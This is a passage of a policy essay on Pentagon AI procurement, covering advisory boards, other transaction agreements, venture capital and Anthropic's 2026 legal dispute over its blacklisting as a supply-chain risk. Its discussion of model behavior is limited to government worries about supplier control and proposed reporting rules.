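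The more recent bodies advise the Pentagon rather than Congress. The 15 people appointed to its Defense Policy Board in the summer of 2026 include Andreessen, defense-technology investor Blake Masters and Palantir's Theo Wold. *Half the Members of Trump's New Pentagon Policy Board* (Cleveland-Stout, 2026) found that half the board works in the military industry. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose Elon Musk of SpaceX, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich for a study of future warfare (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). *Elon Musk tapped for new Pentagon project to study 'future of warfare'* (The News International, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying they would focus on "discovering, developing, and fielding" weapons. Musk and Luckey both run companies that could sell such weapons.

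In 2025, the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) lists them as Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, formerly of Palantir and OpenAI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub argue that the executives' advice on AI strategy could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products.

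The Pentagon now buys some of this advice. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The pages cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes and comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting AI. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and the department's plans for future AI use.

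The four companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting" about the dangers of future AI models, including their own. The stated reason is sensible, since the developers know most about what is coming and the Pentagon wants to avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to emphasize risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

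Company forecasts would be less of a problem if the Pentagon could check them. Toh and Ayoub report that the department has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons systems, which makes it harder for officials to tell a good forecast from a self-serving one. The Pentagon has long depended on contractors for technical knowledge, but now the seller also advises on whether the product is safe.

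### Other transaction agreements

The clearest change in how the Pentagon buys technology is its use of other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard contracting rules, such as those governing competition and contract disputes. The two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the data and intellectual property. NASA first used these agreements in the 1950s.

For a long time these agreements mostly paid for research and prototypes. A company could build a working prototype and then run out of money while waiting for a regular production contract, a gap that people in the business call the "valley of death." In the 2016 NDAA, Congress passed an amendment of fewer than 150 words that let the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production under the same kind of agreement.

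The Bulletin describes how the Pentagon used the provision. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up an office in Silicon Valley, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to buy from technology firms faster. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, came across the provision while reading the act. The unit paired it with a simplified contest in which the Pentagon describes a problem and companies pitch solutions through short papers, slides and demonstrations. The winners get prototype agreements. Because the first contest counts as competition, a company whose prototype works can go on to production without another contest. The company also avoids much of the accounting that would show whether its price is fair, and it is unclear how far a losing rival can challenge the award in court.

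Industry then asked for wider use of these agreements. In 2018 Schmidt praised the unit's use of them in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, and in 2019 he recommended them as chair of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body. In 2023 Sankar told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with them, and a software industry coalition complained to the full committee that the department used them too little. Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025, and a directive from Hegseth that year made them a preferred way to buy software.

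The number of awards rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth about $18 billion. Follow-on production agreements, which the 2016 change made possible, nearly doubled from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in fiscal 2024, but that was still only about an eighth of the total. The totals don't measure the gains of AI firms because they cover many kinds of suppliers, including a biotech company from the cosmetics business that received $2 million to help develop a manufacturing plant.

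People outside the government cannot easily work out what those gains are, because the agreements do not appear in USAspending, the usual database of federal contracts, and the yearly list sent to Congress is not public. The Pentagon may not know either. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many agreements it had, what they were worth or which had moved into production. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, again found problems with the data. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of these agreements, told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The poor records would make any such deals hard to detect.

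The order of events suggests that AI firms did not simply lobby for a loophole and get it. Congress made the crucial change two years before Anduril existed, when the nine firms in the Bulletin's analysis were spending little on defense lobbying. The Pentagon's own Silicon Valley office discovered the provision by reading the act, which would be odd if technology firms had been behind it. Officials had wanted something like it for years. On September 10, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that burdensome rules were driving businesses away from the Pentagon.

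It seems more likely that the policy helped create the lobby. Once Congress had opened a faster route to production, companies and investors could build businesses around it and then had a reason to defend and widen it. Brose's career fits this pattern. He was staff director of the Senate committee when Congress passed the 2016 act, but the company he later joined did not exist yet, so he could hardly have been acting on its behalf.

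The 2025 directive is better evidence of influence, because it gave the industry much of what it had requested for years. But Hegseth wanted faster buying anyway, and so did people in both parties, because they feared falling behind China. Separating influence from agreement would require cases in which the firms wanted something that officials did not.

### Is venture capital a fourth corner?

The companies in Adams's study were mostly large, established manufacturers. Many of the newcomers depend on venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by the Bulletin.

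These investors need the Pentagon to buy much more than it does now. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its defense revenue for the previous fiscal year. That valuation makes sense only if Anduril takes a great deal of business from the primes or the budget for its kind of weapon grows enormously.

A paper quoted by Common Dreams argues that venture capital firms want to bring a product to market quickly and then cash out, so the companies they fund may start production before adequate testing. Hartung and Semler point out that Pentagon officials now go to work for venture capital firms as well as for contractors. An official who joins a venture capital firm could profit from a group of the companies it funds without joining any of them.

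Venture capital investors and the companies they own mostly want the same things from government, so they can be treated as one corner of the triangle. Nobody counted Lockheed's shareholders as a separate corner. There is still a case for calling venture capital a fourth corner, because it funds weapons development before the government pays for it, and investors such as Andreessen fund campaigns and sit on advisory boards in their own right.

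Venture capital probably belongs in the industry corner, though it changes what the industry lobbies for. Unlike a company with one fighter jet to sell, a fund with stakes in thirty companies cares more about the rules for all of them than about any single product, which helps explain why an investment firm would promote other transaction agreements. The government also makes venture investments through In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit fund that serves the intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel put about $2 million into Palantir early on and is still the largest funder of defense technology by one industry group's count.

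### The newcomers' defense

Sankar and Brose argue that the newcomers are trying to enter a closed market. Sankar's 2024 essay *The Defense Reformation* starts with a 1993 Pentagon dinner at which Deputy Secretary William Perry warned contractors to expect deep and lasting cuts. Sankar thinks the mergers that followed cut the military off from commercial innovation, and he recommends more competition, more speed and fewer rules.

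Brose makes a similar complaint about the weapons themselves in *The Kill Chain* (2020), arguing that earlier attempts at modernization mostly produced better versions of what the military already had. He describes service members managing a dozen chat windows at once and copying information by hand from one machine to another.

This is a good reply, because Adams's own complaint was that insiders kept out alternatives. Palantir had to sue the Army in 2016 for the chance to win a contract, relying on a law that requires the Pentagon to consider commercial products first. A full member of an iron triangle shouldn't need to sue for that chance. And if newcomers must lobby to enter a market that the primes dominate, their spending is partly a result of the old triangle.

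The largest technology companies also depend on the Pentagon much less than traditional contractors do. Dailey said that in Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer." Google could lose its military business without changing much. By contrast, more than half of Palantir's revenue since it went public has come from the federal government, according to Gonzalez, writing for the Costs of War project. Palantir and Anduril are therefore much better candidates for an iron triangle than Google or Microsoft. Dependence may also change the companies more than it changes the Pentagon. Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that military money is drawing technology firms away from serving consumers and back toward government contracts.

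The newcomers' defense is less convincing as a prediction. Toh and Ayoub found that much military AI spending has so far gone to a handful of firms, which can profit even when a smaller rival wins a contract. For example, the unmanned-craft makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components. In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Palantir's Maven targeting system has since become a permanent program with long-term funding. Palantir now has the same reasons as Lockheed to protect its position.

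Other transaction agreements, the newcomers' favorite purchasing tool, also partly conflict with their case for competition. These agreements make it easier for a new company to get its first award, but they also let the winner move into production without competing again, which gives it a considerable advantage over later entrants.

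## The Anthropic dispute and other conflicts as tests of the two concepts

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused a contract term that the Pentagon insisted on. The dispute is a useful test of the two concepts because a supplier and officials wanted different things.

If AI buying works as an iron triangle, the two sides should settle such a disagreement quietly, since both lose from a public fight. If they can't, the supplier's allies on the committees should step in, much as members of Congress kept the A-7 in the budget against the Air Force's wishes. If it works as an issue network, the dispute should become public, draw in rival experts and be hard to end. The committees' behavior is a better test than what happens to the supplier, because even a triangle might drop a company that never fully belonged to it.

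### From negotiation to blacklisting

Most of the dates here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the emails, memos and public posts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

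In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

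Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

After the announcement, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote a four-page justification dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

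### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and both answer for how the military fights, but nobody elected Anthropic. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael's lesson from the dispute, that the military's rules cannot be in the hands of "one private company." WFMD quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the Pentagon was refusing to let a supplier add its own rules to the law, not asking to do either of these things.

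Michael also made a practical argument. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which is hard to imagine in combat. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working when troops needed it. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander might reasonably not want to depend on such assurances. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but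 thinks a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He gave different reasons for his two limits. On weapons, he argued that current AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law has fallen behind. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law therefore protects people less than it seems to.

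The Pentagon's argument would be very strong against a company that changed its terms in the middle of an operation, but it is weaker against one that stated its limits in advance and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Amodei's surveillance argument also has a weakness. If the law has fallen behind, Congress should update it. A contract is a poor substitute because it binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can look for another.

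### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws, which define the risk differently.

| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
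| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25, by 2–1 |

Lin had already blocked the 2010-law designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic in March. By August the government had retreated from its most alarming claim, Michael's March 17 warning that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. A week after that warning, he discussed only the risk from future updates, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

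The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation during a war, and upheld it in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic could not access a model already running on military systems, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate," listed with words such as "sabotage," means deliberate deception rather than open enforcement of contract terms. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand.

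The two courts could both be right about the laws, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts conflict over free speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he tied the threat to that term. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, since it cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, but it does much less to explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work.

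On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

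### The replacement suppliers

The Pentagon made agreements with other AI companies without waiting for the courts. OpenAI published its agreement on February 28, and Google reached one in late April. On May 1, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the press release that morning had listed only seven because Oracle joined late.

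OpenAI and Google may not have accepted the same terms. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Both say they oppose using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

If OpenAI's discretion is real, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to what it called a security risk in another supplier. If it isn't, OpenAI's limits are weaker than they sound. The contracts would settle this, but the Pentagon has not published them.

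### What Congress did

The 2010 law requires the defense secretary to notify the relevant congressional committees of a designation. Hegseth sent the letters in early March, after announcing his decision on social media. The letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

Congress also had trouble learning about the new agreements, although in an iron triangle a committee member would normally know what the agency was buying. On July 6, more than two months after the announcement, Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She asked for the full text and whether any of the eight companies had received terms that the Pentagon denied to Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released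 a model.

The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) describes an April hearing at which the committee questioned Hegseth in person. When Senator Jacky Rosen pressed him on AI, he replied, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He also called Anthropic's chief executive, whom he did not name, "an ideological lunatic."

Congress was slower to make new rules. The NDAA for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on more advanced AI. It predated Hegseth's January order, so it did not address the "any lawful use" clause. In late April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing guardrails for military AI, though supporters hoped to add some to the next NDAA. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second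 rule" to give a human operator time to think before an AI weapon fires.

A bipartisan bill appeared in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the proposal by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, both members of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report:

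- who has access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- serious security incidents, such as the theft of those weights, within 72 hours
- material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days

The bill's requirements are useful because they would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, but they don't address Warren's demand that Congress know more about the Pentagon. Reporting rules alone would not settle whether the military may analyze Americans' data in bulk or let a weapon choose its own targets.

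The November elections could matter more than the bill. Williams (2026), in *Defense Business Brief*, refers to a "Democrat-led Congress" in 2027. The majority party chairs the armed services committees, sets hearing topics and can issue subpoenas, so a Democratic majority could demand the contracts rather than request them by letter. Democrats would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to change the law. The NDAA is their best opportunity because presidents are reluctant to veto it.

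### Employees, experts and former officials

Outsiders had forced one change eight years earlier. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to use AI for targeting and other battlefield intelligence, with Google as its main industry partner. Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company withdrew in 2018. Palantir then took over Google's work, as Toh and Mullins recount, and Microsoft and Amazon also joined. The protest did not stop the program, and it changed Google's conduct only for a time, since by 2026 the company was accepting terms that Anthropic would not.

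Far more kinds of people joined the Anthropic dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to advise judges. In April's main round of briefing, 15 supported Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and several technology trade groups. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief as individuals, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

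Not all of these people belong to an issue network in Heclo's sense, which requires knowledge of the problem, not just an opinion. The think-tank analysts, civil-liberties lawyers and former security officials fit well, and so does Thayer, because members of a network can disagree. The employees fit too, since they know the technology and were not arguing for their companies' profit. The theologians are harder to place, because some have probably studied the ethics of war for years, while others may only have joined a coalition for this case. The trade groups have an obvious financial motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from an association of technology companies, argues that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what could get them excluded. But Heclo allowed for interest groups in networks too.

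AI policy fellows may be the closest match to Heclo's account. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Their influence comes, as Heclo described, from knowing a subject that few staff members have time to learn. It is also hard to trace, because fellows work on bills and letters that carry a legislator's name.

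It is hard to find a decision that any of these people changed. Lin based her ruling mainly on the government's own emails and memos. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon despite the 15 briefs, and the Pentagon signed its eight agreements while the argument continued. In October, 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, asked the full court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). If the court agrees, their influence will be difficult to separate from that of Anthropic's own lawyers.

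### Who depends on whom?

Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon has lost control of technology it needs. During the Second World War, government planners dictated terms to industry, but since the late 1970s the government has steadily given up its ability to develop and maintain weapons. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven targeting system, yet Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Claude was one of the models used with Maven during the war in Iran, and military users struggled to remove Claude after the designation.

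The government's own conduct is good evidence for this view. In April, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is very good at finding software flaws. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos a separate national security matter. He wanted to reduce dependence by using more suppliers, and said relying on "any one partner" was irresponsible. Using more suppliers protects the Pentagon if one company refuses, but the Pentagon would still be renting the technology, and the companies could raise prices or impose similar limits.

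The journalist Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death*, which Reason reviewed, argues that technology companies and the arms industry have transformed each other. The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told her that five years ago all his drone companies hoped to make deliveries for Walmart, but that they now put the military first and get 90 percent of their revenue from it. This is one investor's experience with drones, which have unusually obvious military uses, so it may not apply to companies that make general AI models.

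Anthropic's case suggests that the Pentagon can put pressure even on companies that do not depend on its contracts. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, but the company told Lin's court that restoring the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, largely because contractors and other customers might have to leave. Anthropic still refused to give in, which a drone company with one main customer could hardly afford to do. The Pentagon needs the best models more than it needs any particular drone maker, so how much it and a supplier depend on each other varies from one supplier to another.

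### Closed circle, open argument or executive power

The Anthropic dispute shows little sign of the active exchange with congressional committees that an iron triangle requires. A senator on the Armed Services Committee could not get the contracts. The Pentagon announced eight agreements about nine weeks after the break, and Palantir had taken over Google's Maven work in a similar way. Anthropic also lacked the factories and local jobs that give members of Congress a reason to defend a company. These facts could fit an iron triangle replacing an awkward supplier, but a large buyer in an ordinary market would replace a difficult supplier too.

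The issue-network concept explains the argument better than the result. The dispute was public, brought together groups that usually disagree, and was still going in November. But a supplier with a security clearance started it, over terms it had been negotiating privately for months, and outsiders mostly joined after the president had acted.

The decision to blacklist Anthropic is best described as the executive branch acting without the congressional committees. Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media, the written justification came days later, and Congress was notified but had no say. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy, which suggests they were not involved in making it. Neither Adams nor Heclo wrote much about this kind of conflict. Heclo thought issue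 networks weakened presidents, but Trump overrode one with a post. Mitnick's "jelly hexagon" includes courts and presidents, but it doesn't explain why an agency would turn against a supplier.

Congress still had some power, because it wrote both laws that Hegseth used. The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate," and the armed services committees could propose a narrower definition in the next NDAA without waiting for the courts.
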